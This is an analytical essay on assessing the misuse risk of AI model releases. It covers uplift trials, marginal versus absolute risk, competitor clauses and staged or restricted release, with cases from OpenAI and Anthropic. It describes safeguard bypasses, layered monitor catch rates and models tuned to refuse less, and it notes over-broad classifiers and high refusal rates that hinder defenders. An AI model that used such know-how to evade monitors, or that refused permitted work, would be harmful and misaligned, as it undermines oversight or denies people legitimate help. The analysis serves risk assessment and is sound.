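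A model's score doesn't show what a particular person would achieve with it. Somebody has to install the model, choose a target, and recognise whether an attack has worked. Anthropic points out that a model that succeeds only after many attempts may not directly help a novice who needs it to do everything, but could be useful to an expert.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity* (2026) followed one novice for almost a year as they learned to use an AI hacking tool, then compared their performance with that of 29 people who had entered a security competition the year before. The study can show how someone learns, but with only one novice it can't separate the effect of the tool from talent or practice.

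*Helpful or Harmful* (2026) has a stronger design, but it concerns defence. Each participant tries to repair flaws in four programs, with 30 minutes for each, and can use a language model on two of them. Each program is given to some participants with the model and to others without it. A trial of attacking skills could use the same design with programs built for the purpose.

### A trial for a combination

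All these trials measure what a whole model adds. To learn what a combination of fine-tuning methods adds, a developer would need more groups. For the bug-finder, there would be six:

| What the group can use | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| The internet and the best models already available | The baseline for uplift |
| The same, plus the unmodified model | The effect of the original model |
| The same, plus a version with one kind of training (three groups) | The effect of each method alone |
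| The same, plus the full combination | The total uplift, and whether it exceeds what the separate effects predict |

The most important comparison for the release is between the last group and the first. The company should name it as the main comparison in advance, because six groups make 15 possible pairs, and at least one is likely to show a striking difference by chance. Comparing the other groups shows where the uplift comes from. To measure interactions between particular pairs of methods, the company would also need three groups with two kinds of training each.

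**Sample size.** A rough formula for the number of people per group is

n ≈ 8.6 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 8.6 in the formula gives a 90% chance of detecting a real increase and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If 10% of people succeed at baseline and the company wants to detect a rise to 20%, it needs about 215 people per group, or 1,290 in all. Detecting a rise to 30% takes only about 65 per group. For a doubling of the 6.6% success rate in the laboratory trial, the formula gives about 350 per group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A small pilot is therefore worth running to find tasks that are neither nearly impossible nor trivial for the baseline group.

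Having each person work under several conditions, as in *Helpful or Harmful*, would reduce these numbers, because people differ so much in ability. The order of conditions must vary, since people improve with practice. In the Amazon study, for example, one group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second, but no group spent a second day revising without the model. Any improvement could be partly due to the extra day.

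**Participants.** The people in the trial should resemble those who would get access. If the company plans to publish the weights, it should include both novices and working security engineers and report their results separately. Gupta and colleagues set a maximum level of education for each kind of weapon, and a minimum for all but nuclear weapons, so it is clear whom their results describe. The company should also train people to use the model and pay them for success. In the laboratory trial, participants had four hours of training with language models, but 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. Since models sometimes do better without a novice, the company should also test each version without a participant.

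**Refusals.** For an open release, every group with a model should get a version that doesn't refuse, as in Anthropic's planning trials. For a hosted release, the company could add a group that uses the combination with all its safeguards, to see how much uplift the safeguards prevent. It shouldn't assume they prevent much, because 89.6% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

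**Harmless tasks.** Participants could attack programs that the company has written for the trial and put on computers with no outside connection. The flaws in these programs should be new, so that nobody can look up the answers. A few participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found some of the test questions online.

Before the trial, the company has to decide how much uplift would change its release decision. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the range of the measure, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this test. Amazon then retrained the model, strengthened its filters and tested it again, and the new version stayed below the threshold.

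Requiring uplift to be statistically significant gives developers a reason to run small trials, because the fewer people take part, the less likely any uplift is to be significant. If 3 of 30 people succeed at baseline and 7 of 30 succeed with the combination, the success rate rises by 13 percentage points, but the difference isn't statistically significant, so a developer could report no material uplift.

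It would be safer to rule out material uplift only if the whole 95% interval is below the threshold. Suppose the bug-finding company sets its threshold at 10 percentage points. If 22 of 215 people succeed at baseline and 52 of 215 succeed with the combination, the increase is 14 points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 21. The company can't be sure that the true uplift is above 10 points, but it can't rule that out either.

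No published trial appears to have this design. Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial comes closest. It had groups using the internet, an older model or a newer one, plus runs by the model alone. But the two models differ in many ways, so the trial can't show what any particular training method added.

The full design would also be too expensive for most small companies. A cheaper version would use automated tests to compare the separate methods, and recruit people only for the baseline, the unmodified model and the combination. That takes about 645 people instead of 1,290. The company would be unsure which method caused the uplift, but it could still measure how much the finished model helps.

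## Compared with what is a risk new?

The result of an uplift trial depends heavily on what the comparison group can use. The bug-finder will look much more dangerous if that group has only an internet search than if the group also has the best existing models. Anyone who claims that a release adds "new" risk also has to choose a baseline.

Absolute risk is the total risk with the model available, whatever else exists. Marginal risk is the part that the release adds:

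marginal risk = risk with the release − risk under the baseline

Suppose criminals now break into 500 hospital systems a year, and publishing the bug-finder would raise this to 520. The absolute risk is then 520 break-ins a year, and the marginal risk is 20. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, note that marginal risk is generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare and their total probability is hard to estimate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends giving the increase as an amount rather than a percentage, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

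### One model, several baselines

The bug-finder solves 41 of 100 exercises. With some invented scores for the alternatives, its apparent contribution varies a great deal:

| Baseline | Exercises solved | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| A novice with internet search and no AI | 1 | +40 |
| The model before the company's training | 4 | +37 |
| The best model anyone can download | 12 | +29 |
| A leading hosted model with its safeguards on | 10 | +31 |
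| The same hosted model with its safeguards off | 60 | −19 |

The comparison with the unmodified model measures what the company's training achieved. It doesn't show what attackers would gain, because they may already have something better.

The last row shows what AI can do, but attackers can't get the hosted model in that form without defeating its safeguards. For a decision about publishing weights, the most relevant baseline is usually the best alternative attackers can use, which here solves 12.

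*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI from those that include the riskiest models already available. California's SB 53 is closer to the first kind, because its exclusion for public information doesn't cover information available only from other foundation models. It is often unclear which kind developers' policies use.

### The Kapoor framework and the NTIA report

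Current practice owes much to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024). They defined the marginal risk of open-weight models as how much these models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond that posed by closed models or existing technologies, such as web search. They surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse and concluded that most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. Researchers who disagreed about the danger had often examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

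Their framework has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. For the bug-finder, they might look like this:

| Step | Application to the bug-finder |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Criminals with modest skills use software flaws to enter hospital systems |
| Assess the existing risk | Find out how often they succeed with today's tools |
| Assess existing defences | Find out how quickly hospitals install security fixes |
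| Show the marginal risk | Compare attackers' success with and without the bug-finder |
| Assess how hard the new risk is to defend against | Estimate how many flaws software makers could find first with the same model |
| State uncertainty and assumptions | Say, for instance, that the exercises may be easier than real hospital software |

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues considered the marginal risk low in some areas, including automated searches for software flaws. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, models started completing expert-level hacking tasks in 2025. Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows for such changes, but it covers only deliberate misuse, so a developer would have to assess emergent misalignment separately.

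The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, took a similar approach in a July 2024 report on open weights. NTIA counted a risk from open-weight models as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from comparable closed models, greater than the risk from less capable AI models and other technologies, and additional to the risk from weights already in circulation.

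These conditions suit the question NTIA had to answer, whether the government should treat open weights differently. They are too narrow for a developer's release decision. If an open model and a closed one would help terrorists equally, the first condition excludes that risk, however large it is. NTIA itself warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

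It also pointed out that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence for restricting a model may emerge only after its release. NTIA (2024) nevertheless recommended monitoring open models without mandating restrictions at that time. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA wanted the government to track, among other things, how long open models take to acquire the capabilities of leading closed ones.

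### Later versions and critics

No single framework has replaced these two. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still uses marginal risk, and sets the level of scrutiny by comparing an open model with the closed frontier. A model above that frontier would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one well below it would get only simplified tests and industry self-governance. The weakness is that a model can move into the lighter category just because closed models have improved, even though it is as dangerous as before.

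Other researchers object to using a moving baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI with mature safety-critical industries, most of which judge acceptable risk against a stable baseline. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparing each model with earlier AI, instead of with people or older tools, can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

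*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the concept of marginal risk altogether. Its author imagines a badly secured laboratory with a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, and argues that other people's dangerous work would not excuse the laboratory's. In the discussion, the author suggested that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter disputed this with a case of three developers who each independently pose an 80% risk.

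If that means an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Without one of the developers, it would be 96%. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore 3.2 percentage points, about 1/31 of the total. The reply's arithmetic is right, but the result also supports the author's worry, because all three developers could report a small marginal risk while doing something extremely dangerous.

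### What "net new" means

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses an older baseline to decide which dangers the company should track. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI calls an outcome net new if existing tools and resources, such as those of 2021, are not enough to achieve it as described without frontier AI. The description includes the scale, the type of attacker and the cost.

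Each of these details can make a familiar kind of harm net new:

- **Attacker:** professionals can already break into a hospital's systems, but with the bug-finder a teenager could too.
- **Scale:** a gang that now breaks into 10 hospitals a year could break into 1,000.
- **Cost:** an attack that needs $200,000 worth of expert labour could cost $500.

Whether a risk is new, like whether it is foreseeable, depends on how precisely someone describes the outcome. "A hospital break-in" is not net new, but "a hospital break-in by a teenager for $500" may be. A single such break-in would still fall short of OpenAI's separate severity threshold, so a small company would need a lower one.

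OpenAI uses this criterion, whose baseline predates modern AI, to select areas to track, not to decide whether a particular model is safe to release. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the current risk from other developers' models and the safeguards on them. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with existing technology more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases, because the company would have no meaningful way to intervene after release.

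### When a rival releases first

Some policies let a developer weaken its safeguards after a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues found that at least 6 of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors:

| Developer | Policy as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
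| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Might adjust its security if a model was not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Treated a model as critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
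| Amazon | Looked for material uplift over public research and existing tools, possibly including other models |

These clauses had broadened over time. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed such a change only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. The version in the table applied more generally, and it committed Anthropic to acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government for regulation. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy.

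OpenAI's clause allows it to weaken its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms what its rival has done and concludes that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one. The clause could lead to that, but OpenAI would still need safeguards. OpenAI may change the clause when it revises the framework.

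The case for such clauses is that safeguards achieve little if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere. Suppose the bug-finding company spends $300,000 a year on vetting its users, and a rival then publishes the weights of an equally good model. The vetting may now stop few attackers, and the company might protect more people by using the money to fix hospital software. A developer that keeps costly safeguards can also lose customers to one that doesn't.

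But a rival with weaker safeguards isn't enough to support the argument. Suppose a developer's safeguards stop 950 of 1,000 harmful attempts, its rival's stop half, and everyone who fails with the first model tries the second. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, 525 attempts eventually succeed. If the developer then weakens its safeguards so that they stop only 550, 725 attempts succeed, which is 200 more, even though its safeguards are still stronger than its rival's. The change would be harmless only if the rival's model stopped nobody and every attacker knew about that model and could switch to it.

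Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers always know about the riskiest model or can easily switch to it. They also think two risky models are probably more useful together than one. A second model can also cause accidental harm, for example by giving bad medical advice to people who never used the first. Developers may misjudge their rivals' models, because a company's publicity can exaggerate what its model can do and some of its safeguards may be invisible from outside.

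A developer that recognised a risk and later weakened its protection could also face legal consequences, because it could hardly call the resulting harm unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare several risky models to several asbestos mines that exposed the same worker. Any two exposures would have been enough to make him ill, so each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have changed nothing, but some courts would hold all the operators liable.

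Comparison with competitors can also improve safety. Under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so each improvement makes the standard stricter. Under the rival-release clauses, by contrast, the least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone else.

### How fast the baseline moves

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two recent open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

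AISI gave the models 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also used simulated networks, including one with a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier even when released, so its lag there was probably longer than the headline range.

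AISI noted several limits to the estimate. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The networks had no active defenders, and AISI treated their results as weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than separate tasks. The estimate covers only cybersecurity and can't show whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later joint test by AISI and its US counterpart, the open-weight Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models.

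Even with these limits, a baseline can go out of date within one release cycle. Suppose the hosted model that solves 60 exercises came out in March, when the best downloadable model solved 12. If the same lag applied to these exercises, a model that solves 60 would become downloadable sometime between July and October. The bug-finder, unchanged, would go from solving 29 more exercises than the best downloadable model to solving 19 fewer. Waiting would therefore have reduced the marginal risk of publishing it, while the absolute risk rose.

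The lag also affects the rival-release clauses. AISI encountered few safeguards when it tested both open models. If that pattern continues, most closed developers could point to a comparable and less protected model within months of each release, and a clause written for exceptional cases could apply most of the time.

A less capable open model can still add risk by being cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Under OpenAI's criterion, a price drop that large could make an old kind of attack count as net new.

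### Eight small releases

Suppose the best available model lets novices complete some dangerous task 20% of the time, and experts consider anything above 50% unacceptable. Eight developers then publish models in turn. Each model raises the success rate by 4 percentage points, and each developer applies the same test, which allows a release that adds no more than 5 points to what is already available:

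20% → 24% → 28% → 32% → 36% → 40% → 44% → 48% → 52%

Every release passes, but the eighth crosses the 50% threshold. Comparing each model with its developer's last fully assessed version would not catch this, because each developer in the example releases only one model. Measuring relative increases would make the drift look even milder, because the first release raises the success rate by a fifth, while the one that crosses the threshold raises it by only a twelfth.

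In their study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues urged developers of open-weight models to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could reach High or Critical without any clear jump. Their own model fits this pattern fairly well, since its lead over DeepSeek R1-0528 on external biology tests was roughly the size of one step in the example.

Three possible remedies would stop the series at different points:

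| Rule | First release it stops |
|---|---|
| No more than 5 points above the latest model | None |
| Fixed baseline: no more than 5 points above the original 20% | Second, at 28% |
| Cumulative limit: all releases in a year may add 15 points in total | Fourth, at 36%, if all come within a year |
| Absolute ceiling: no release above 50% | Eighth, at 52% |

The limits chosen here matter as much as the type of rule. For instance, a fixed baseline of 20% with an allowance of 30 points is the same as a ceiling of 50%.

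The advantage of a fixed baseline is that other developers can't move it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk without language models and estimates it from historical rates, past incidents and expert judgement. Such a baseline gets harder to reproduce as AI spreads through search engines and office software. It can also lead a developer to withhold a useful model when attackers already have an equivalent, and withholding it then protects almost nobody.

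A cumulative limit deals directly with the eight releases, but someone has to add up the risk contributed by competing companies. It would also encourage developers to release early, since the first three use up most of the allowance and the fourth gets none for a model that adds no more risk than theirs. If the allowance is renewed every year, the limit only slows the increase in total risk.

An absolute ceiling is the most direct protection against an unacceptable total, if someone can estimate that total. Developers mostly use capability thresholds, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that these often neglect outside factors such as who the attackers are. A ceiling also needs a safety margin, particularly for open weights. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests setting thresholds well below expert performance, perhaps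 at half that level. If experts succeeded at the task 80% of the time, the ceiling would be 40% and would stop the sixth release instead of the eighth.

Combining a ceiling with a current baseline seems better than any single rule. The ceiling shows whether the total danger is acceptable, and the current baseline shows how much one developer could reduce it by restricting its model. If the total is too high but the marginal risk is close to zero, restricting one more model will not help much. Hospitals would gain more from faster security fixes, and only a government or an industry-wide agreement could limit what all developers do together.

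## Which findings justify staged or restricted release?

Once a developer has estimated how much risk a release would add, it has to decide whether staging the release would reduce that risk enough to justify the delay. A stage justifies the delay only if it can reveal a problem, or reduce the harm from one, while the developer can still change the release plan.

### What a stage is worth

A simple formula covers the first of these benefits:

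expected gain = p × d × H − C

Here p is the chance of a serious problem, d is the chance that the stage finds it, H is the harm the developer could then avoid, and C is the loss from the delay. In an invented example, p is 2%, d is 50%, H is 1,000 units and C is 5 units. The stage prevents an expected 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10 units of harm, so the expected gain is 10 − 5 = 5 units. If the stage can't detect the problem, d is zero and the developer loses 5 units. The stage breaks even if it has a 25% chance of finding the problem.

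The harm a stage could prevent depends on how the developer could respond to problems if it skipped the stage. With published weights, the preventable harm may be the full 1,000 units. If the developer hosts the model and could withdraw it after 100 units of harm, a stage could prevent only those 100, and the expected gain would be 1 − 5 = −4. The same stage can therefore be worthwhile before an open-weight release but not before a hosted one.

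A stage can also reduce harm even if it reveals no problems. Suppose software makers get early access to the bug-finder and fix enough flaws to remove 30% of the harm. That prevents an expected 0.02 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 6 units of harm, just enough to offset the delay even if d is zero.

The net benefit of repeating a stage soon disappears. If the first stage finds nothing, the chance that a problem exists falls from 2% to about 1%. A second stage, equally good and independent of the first, would gain only 0.05 units, and a third would lose about 2.5.

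The hardest number to estimate is d, which depends on the kind of problem. If a model does something dangerous in 1 session out of 10,000, the chance of observing it at least once in a stage with 1,000 sessions is less than 10%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 sessions, assuming somebody recognises the problem when it happens. Vetted security engineers may well notice that a model deletes files it should leave alone, but their sessions will reveal very little about what criminals would do with the model, because the vetting keeps criminals out.

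The developer also has to be willing to delay the next stage because of what it finds, since otherwise the stages only set the timing of the launch.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe the nine months that followed:

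| 2019 | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| February | The version with 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million parameters, plus sample outputs from all four versions |
| August | 774 million parameters |
| November | 1.5 billion parameters |

Nobody could undo any of these releases, since anyone could download each version. OpenAI was using the smaller versions to learn about the larger ones it still held back.

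OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse in public forums. Most of these people seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussions, so OpenAI's well-publicised caution may have drawn some of the attention the company was worried about. They also acknowledged that they could hardly observe state-backed groups. In the formula, d was fairly high for amateurs and close to zero for the most capable attackers.

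Outside partners learned more about the model itself. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to judge news stories selected from GPT-2's better outputs. People found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and stories from the two larger versions credible about 75% of the time, similar to real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up that didn't hand-pick the stories found a smaller difference in credibility between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million versions. This was useful to know before the last release because it suggested that the final step would add less than the one before.

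Other partners, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. The models produced text consistent with each ideology, and an existing detector became much worse at recognising it as machine-written. OpenAI found a similar but smaller effect. One of its simple detectors identified 83–85% of samples correctly, but only 76% after GPT-2 was fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. Testing only the unmodified model would have made detection look easier than it was.

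Critics had two main objections. The first was that others could build the same model. Students at Brown University published a similar one, partly to prove that it was feasible, and Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his own version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that motivated people could replicate the larger versions whatever OpenAI did. The second objection was that releasing large models helps defenders. The researchers behind GROVER, a similar model for generating and detecting fake news, argued this because their largest model was good at recognising machine-written text. OpenAI replied that a release also enables misuse and that detectors can be evaded.

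The absence of visible misuse of GPT-2 could mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that the model was never dangerous enough to need a delay. The partners' experiments are better evidence for staging because they produced specific findings while OpenAI could still withhold the largest version.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined functions from two existing tools. Deep research searched many sources and wrote reports, and Operator carried out tasks in a web browser. OpenAI added a command line with limited network access, as well as connections to services such as Google Drive. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent also used a new model from the same family as o3, so the training and the tools changed at the same time.

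OpenAI treated the launch as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Its previous models were already close to the threshold, and OpenAI argued that each recent improvement might look minor but that together "steps like these can move the model across the High capability threshold". This is a sensible way to handle a series of small gains.

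The agent scored highest among the models tested on finding errors in laboratory protocols, though below the experts, but did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. In the outside review *ChatGPT Agent*, ailabwatch judged that the agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's own tests.

OpenAI would have needed to test both the old and the new model with both the old and the new tools to separate the effect of training from that of the tools. It published only parts of this comparison. With browsing, o3 and the agent both scored above 20% at every stage of the long questions about biological threats, which suggests that browsing mattered more there than the new training. Browsing also helped somewhat with practical know-how, but not with replicating AI research papers. The system card has no results for o3 with the agent's complete set of tools, so readers can't tell from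 it how much the new training contributed.

In SecureBio's tests, the agent performed at about o3's level on tasks that needed little searching, and better on those that required combining several sources. It answered four of ten very hard biology questions correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. However, SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which biases the comparison against o3, and a model no better than o3 would get at least four right about one time in 20. During another part of the testing, the agent apparently stopped using its long chains of searches and code, and its scores fell below o3's. This also suggests that the agent's advantage comes from its tools, though it wasn't a controlled experiment.

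Two virologists noticed that they could get background knowledge, an experimental design, protocols and practical help from the agent in one interaction. Separate questions would not have revealed this. Other experts warned that the agent still made errors that could delay a fairly experienced person by months.

OpenAI launched the agent with extra safeguards instead of waiting for a clearer answer. The model refused dangerous requests, one monitor identified conversations about biology, and a second monitor checked those for dangerous content. On difficult prompts from biologists, the model responded safely 87.9% of the time. In separate tests, the first monitor caught 96% of the biology conversations and the second caught 84% of the dangerous content. If the layers failed independently, about 2.4% of such prompts would get a dangerous answer past all three. The true figure could be higher,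 because a prompt that gets past one layer may also get past the next. The second monitor also flagged acceptable outputs, which made up about a third of its flags in a deliberately hard test.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called a "handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies". Over the next two months, it built safeguards for a wider release. On 9 June it launched a newer model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, but classifiers passed requests about hacking and most requests about biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted the hacking restrictions for Mythos 5 and released it only to vetted defenders of important software.

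Anthropic admitted that it had made the classifiers overly broad so that it could release Fable 5 quickly. They intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, though a biologist would have met them far more often. (Anthropic also staged subscribers' access to Fable 5, but because of limited computing capacity. Not every gradual launch is a safety measure.)

Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and had not found one. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

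Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the danger. In the company's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the bypass added little risk. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupted more ordinary coding. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Pre-release tests had missed a bypass that outsiders found within days, but Anthropic could withdraw and repair the model because it had kept the weights.

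Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 shows the effect of safeguards, not of fine-tuning. The card mentions "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" but not what each part of the training contributed. This matters because Mythos-class models, without explicit training for the task, beat specialised biology models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic cited this result when explaining why it now blocked biology so broadly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same two-form release in September.

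### Specialised versions for vetted users

OpenAI has also fine-tuned models for a single field and offered them only to approved users:

| Model | 2026 | Intended users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | April | Vetted security companies, organisations and researchers |
| GPT-Rosalind | April | Approved life-science organisations |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Updated in June | Vetted security companies and researchers |
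| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August | Approved defenders doing advanced security work |

GPT-5.6-Cyber is the most informative, because OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares it with the model it came from, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained it both to improve at certain hacking tasks and to refuse less. The share of advanced security requests that each version completed was:

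| | Ordinary access | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Not reported | 95.0% |

Vetted access to GPT-5.6 Sol removes the filters around the model but leaves its own refusals in place, and the completion rate barely changes. Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the difference in completion rates. Without a completion rate for the fine-tuned model with the ordinary filters on, we can't tell how well those filters would have contained it.

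The effect on skill was much less consistent. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on one benchmark at turning known flaws into attacks, and it was better at finding serious new flaws. It did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes partly to its shorter reports. It also trailed GPT-5.6 Sol on a harder exploitation benchmark, though the gap narrowed when both models had more turns. OpenAI rated it High but not Critical, like the original.

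These results are the closest of the 2026 cases to a before-and-after test of fine-tuning, but the training aimed to increase both skill and willingness to help. A version trained only to refuse less would have shown how much each contributed to the improvement. The jump from 2% to 95% was still enough to justify restricting release, because a model that will help with almost any attack shouldn't be available to everyone, even if its maximum skill has hardly changed. OpenAI therefore checks users' identities, monitors their work and requires them to attest that it is authorised.

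### GPT-6 Astra

Astra's restrictions were based on stronger evidence of capability. In expert-led tests that OpenAI reported, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version at launch could review code for security but would not create exploits.

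OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol as finished models, so its account of the Critical rating doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning either. OpenAI didn't need to isolate that effect to decide who should have access, but doing so would matter to a developer trying to predict whether similar training would change another model in the same way.

On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents built from Astra and existing agent functions. This was another combination, made less than a month after the launch. If a release stage tested Astra only in short conversations, evaluators would learn little about an agent that runs all the time.

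### Matching the finding to the release

A developer's evidence will usually support one of four findings, each of which calls for a different response:

| Finding | Suitable response | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| No material change | Ordinary release, with monitoring | A new tool, more training or a serious incident |
| Uncertain change | Temporary restrictions, plus a test or stage that can resolve the uncertainty | A clear result, or the end of a fixed period |
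| A change that safeguards can contain | Hosted release with the dangerous functions blocked, and fuller access for vetted users | Evidence that the safeguards fail or block too much |
| A change that publishing the weights would make permanent | Keep the weights private | Better defences, or an equally capable model that is already public |

A finding of "no material change" requires a test that could have detected a change, so a negative result from a very small uplift trial belongs in the second row. The finding also depends on the baseline, as it did in OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss, and on the total risk.

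ChatGPT agent belongs in the second row, as did Astra in August 2026, when OpenAI couldn't rule out a Critical rating. Restrictions make sense here because the developer can lift them later but can't undo the harm from a bad release. They should come with a plan for resolving the uncertainty. If the question is how much the model helps novices, a controlled trial would be more useful than giving 50 experts access for three months, which won't answer it.

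The third row assumes that the safeguards work against the people most likely to attack them. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 show how a developer can give different users different functions without training two models. But if Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5, it would also be publishing those of Mythos 5.

For the same reason, a finding can belong in the third row for a hosted release and in the fourth for an open one. The bug-finder is much more capable than anything attackers can download, so the company could reasonably sell hosted access to vetted customers and ask software makers to use it first. Before the stage starts, the company should write down what would stop it from expanding access, such as a customer attacking somebody else's system or a customer's fine-tuned version solving 60 exercises instead of 41. It should also set a date for the next decision so that a temporary restriction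 doesn't become permanent through neglect.

The company need not keep the weights private permanently either. It can reconsider if someone else publishes a comparable model, provided the total risk is still acceptable.

### Delay, unequal access and leaks

Restrictions delay benefits as well as harm. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates, and each flaw they fail to fix remains open to attackers. This is a serious objection, particularly if criminals already have a comparable open-weight model. The best reply is to give defenders access first, so they can fix flaws while everyone else waits. Developers should also count the lost benefits honestly. In the invented case above, a stage isn't worth running if those losses exceed 10 units.

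Another objection is that restricted access lets a company choose who benefits. GPT-Rosalind's first customers included Amgen and Moderna, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), and a small biotech firm might reasonably wonder when it will get access. The company also has a commercial interest in the choice. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue while it limited Astra's full abilities to a handful of partners. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026), but the programme he was describing still began with vetted users.

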